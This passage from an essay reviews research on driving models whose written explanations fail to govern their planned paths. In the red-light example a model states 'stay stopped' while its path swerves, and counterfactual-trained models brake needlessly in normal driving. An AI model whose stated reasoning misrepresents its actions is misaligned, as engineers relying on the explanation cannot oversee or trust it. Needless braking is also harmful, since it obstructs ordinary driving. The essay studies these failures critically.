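To measure the benefit of reasoning, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with half a billion parameters. Each version generated six paths, and the score was the average displacement error of whichever path came closest to the human's over about six seconds:

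| What the model learned to output | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Names of actions, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Reasoning, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Reasoning reduced the error by 5 per cent in ordinary scenes and 13 per cent in difficult ones. This fits the idea that knowledge from text helps most where recordings are scarce. But in the difficult scenes, just over half the improvement came from naming the action, such as "gentle decelerate", without giving a reason. The score is also lenient, since a model that planned to run a red light in five of its six paths could still do well if the sixth stopped.

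The researchers also ran closed-loop tests in 75 difficult simulated scenes. Compared with a version that output only paths, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters with other road users. It also drove a car successfully on city streets. But the simulator's measures don't include red-light violations, so the simulated results don't show whether it obeys signals better.

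### A model that drives just as well blind

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested other models and found little support for the obvious explanation of such gains, which is that the model works out what to do and then does it.

The researchers built the DriveMind dataset from about 50,000 moments in nuPlan. For each moment, GPT-4.1 received the images, a description of the scene and the path the human driver took, and wrote an explanation of the driver's decision. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, with different parts of the data removed. The full version received camera images and text giving the car's speed, its positions over the past three seconds and the next point on its route.

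| What the model received | What it output | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route | Reasoning and path | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route | Path only | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route, no images | Path only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images only | Reasoning and path | 54.6 | 79.2 |

(Scores are out of 100, for paths of three seconds.)

Removing the reasoning made no difference, and neither did removing both the reasoning and the images. The model without images matched the full one in scenes where a car sets off across a junction with traffic lights, although nothing in its input showed whether the light was green. It could presumably continue whatever motion the text described, which is another case of the copycat problem.

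The test is partly at fault. Three seconds is short, and nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations, so the models hardly needed to see the light to score well. Song and colleagues agree that the high scores reflect a weak test. But the result still shows that training on this data gave the models little incentive to connect what they wrote to where they drove.

The researchers also let the full model write its explanation, replaced the decision in it with an incompatible one from another scene, and had the model generate its path from there. The scores barely changed, at 92.4 in open loop and 92.2 in closed loop. They should have fallen sharply if the path had depended on the written decision.

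### "Stay stopped", and a path that moves

Song and colleagues also developed a test called a causal probe, which needs no retraining and is unrelated to the linear probes used on Othello-GPT. They leave the images alone and slightly falsify the text about the car's motion by adding a sideways speed equal to a fraction δ of its forward speed. If the model fully applied the false speed, the end of its planned path would move sideways by δ × v × T metres, where v is the forward speed and T is the length of the path in seconds. The researchers divide the actual change in the endpoint by this distance. A result of 0 means that the false speed had no effect, and 1 means that it had its full effect.

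For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a δ of 0.1 adds a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, or 3 metres over a three-second path. In 300 scenes, the researchers tested a version of the model that had also had reinforcement learning:

| δ | Average change in endpoint | Change relative to the false speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
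| 0.30 | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

One of their examples involves a car waiting at a red light while pedestrians are nearby. With the correct motion data, the model wrote that the car should stay stopped, and its path stayed still. With the false sideways speed, it still wrote that the car should stay stopped because of the red light and the pedestrians, but its path now swerved to the side. (A fraction of zero is zero, so the researchers must have used some other offset if the car was completely stationary.)

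The explanation called for no movement at all, but the path included some. The path didn't necessarily cross the stop line, so the model may not have broken the red-light rule it stated. Still, an engineer who read only the explanation would not have known about the movement.

The probe is a little unfair because its images all come from a single moment, and a still image can't show whether a car is sliding sideways. It is therefore reasonable for the model to rely on its speed data, and a result near 1 could simply mean that it does. Results above 2 are harder to explain this way, because the path moved more than twice as far as the false speed implied.

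Another version of the probe partly avoids this problem. The researchers kept the current speed but mirrored the car's past positions, so a car that had drifted left appeared to have drifted right. In every sample they inspected, the explanation still supported the correct direction, but the path went the other way.

GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model with no special training for driving, also failed the sideways-speed test, though less badly, with a result of 1.35 at δ = 0.1. GPT-4o is an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

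The researchers then tried rewarding explanations that mentioned the traffic lights, signs and obstacles in the scene. The models learned to mention more than 70 per cent of them on average, but the better explanations had almost no effect on how the models drove. At a δ of 0.1, the endpoint still moved by 5.77 metres, compared with 5.89 metres before.

### Asking what would have happened

One remedy is to train models to reason more about causes before they act. Some developers do this with counterfactual questions, such as whether a crash would have happened if a pedestrian had waited for the signal. Oh and Lee used 8,005 dashcam videos of accidents, hazards and normal driving to test the effects of this training.

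They trained two versions of each of five vision-language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Both versions described the scene and then chose to stop, decelerate or keep going. One version also had to ask and answer a counterfactual question before deciding. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed the largest shift overall:

| Correct decision | Share correct without counterfactuals | Share correct with counterfactuals |
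|---|---|---|
| Stop | 21.7% | 45.7% |
| Decelerate | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Keep going | 59.3% | 45.1% |

All five models got better at videos where the car should stop and worse at those where it should keep going. Keeping going was the right answer in half of the test videos, so Qwen's overall accuracy fell slightly, from about 45 to 43 per cent. A program that always answered "keep going" would have got 50 per cent. Counterfactual training had made the model more cautious but no better at telling when caution was needed, much as the extra tokens in RedLight-VLA may have done. The shift towards caution remained after reinforcement learning.

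Oh and Lee then tested whether the models' decisions depended on the cause of the accident by masking either the object that caused it, an irrelevant object or a piece of background. People mostly changed their decision only when the cause was hidden. The counterfactual version of Qwen changed its decision in 52 per cent of cases when the cause was hidden, 55 per cent for an irrelevant object and 52 per cent for background. Some of these changes may be random, because a model that samples its answers can give different ones to the same video, but random variation can't explain why hiding the cause had no more effect than hiding the background.

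In videos of normal driving, where stopping or slowing down was always wrong, the counterfactual version of Qwen did so 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the ordinary version. The counterfactual version's figure rose to 72 per cent when the researchers inserted text about a hazard, and to 79 per cent when they inserted text unrelated to safety. The inserted text affected the decision, apparently regardless of its meaning.

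This caution can look like progress on the usual measures. On a separate set of ordinary driving data, a model trained with counterfactuals moved at least half a metre to the side in 1.9 per cent of its paths, compared with 6.6 per cent for a model trained without them. In scenes where the human driver moved sideways, the figures were 5.6 and 18.9 per cent. Most of the recorded driving was straight, so a model that rarely turns can have a low average error.

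Another model generated the labels, and when people checked 100 of them, they found serious errors in 14, although the main pattern was similar on the other 86. Oh and Lee also caution that their results may not apply to closed models or to specialised ones such as Alpamayo-R1.

### Can training tie the words to the driving?

The explanations from Song and colleagues' models were often right but hardly affected the path. Learning to write counterfactuals did change the decisions of Oh and Lee's models, but not in a way that depended on what had caused the danger. The later study is therefore evidence that reasoning in words can affect what a driving model does.

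Alpamayo-R1's developers can also reply that they trained for agreement between words and actions, which the other researchers didn't. Their results suggest that the reasoning helps, since it reduced the error in difficult scenes by 8 per cent over three seconds and by 13 per cent over the full path. The larger reduction over the full path is what we'd expect if reasoning helps most once the car's current motion is no longer a good guide to where it will go, and Song and colleagues tested only the first three seconds.

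But agreement between the explanation and the path doesn't show that the explanation controls the path. If the model is going to stop because the car ahead has stopped, but writes that it is stopping for a red light, the program that checks for agreement finds "stop" in both the text and the path and gives the full reward. A model could also earn this reward by learning to predict its own path and writing an explanation to match. The driving might have improved because practice at writing explanations improved how the network represents the scene, even if the text has no effect once the car is on the road.

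Song and colleagues point out that the work on Alpamayo-R1 measures how well the model drives but does not test whether its reasoning causes the driving. A simple test would be to change the model's written reasoning from "stop for the red light" to "continue through the green light" and see whether its path changes. It might not, since Manalu, Wazir and colleagues found a weak link between stated reasons and driving.

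It isn't obvious that engineers should want the path to follow the edited text, though, because a car that drove through a visible red light on account of one wrong sentence would be dangerous. Something similar happened in Austin, when a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. A careful driver who says "green" by mistake while looking at a red light will still stop. The explanation should influence the path, but the car should also check the explanation against what its cameras show.

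### Words without the world

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds that make up words, and meaning as the relation between those words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts one person off and answers in their place. It manages small talk well enough. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never come across bears or sticks.

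Today's language models would answer the question about the bear quite well, because people have written so much about bears and sticks. Some critics conclude that enough text can supply meaning. Bender and Koller can answer that useful replies don't prove that the system connects its words to the world. This disagreement is much the same as the one about whether understanding a red light consists only of abilities.

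Their argument has a narrower and more useful application to driving. A model trained only on text is the reverse of Brandom's parrot, because it can write out what follows from a red light but has never had to pick one out in a street.

A vision-language-action model is meant to connect language with what it sees and does. Its training pairs the words "red light" with images of red lights, and those images with drivers' braking. Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained on form alone, so it doesn't rule out such a model learning what the words mean. Supporters of these models can argue that images and actions supply the link between words and the world that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacked.

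The experiments suggest that supplying the words isn't enough. Sellars distinguished moves from seeing something to saying it, from one sentence to another, and from saying something to doing it. In Song and colleagues' red-light case, the model made the first two moves, describing the red light correctly and concluding that it should stay stopped, but it didn't stay stopped. It resembled a version of Hart's observer who can recite the highway code but doesn't use it to decide where to walk. In Oh and Lee's models, words influenced decisions more strongly, but hiding the cause of the danger had no special effect.

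The link was available in the training data, but the models could do well without it. The same problem arose with the traffic light and the car ahead, where learning the right cue would have done little to improve a network's performance. Song and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which they haven't yet tested. Engineers would train the model on examples with the same text but different images and correct answers. If two examples differ only in whether the light is green or red, a model can get both right only by using the light.
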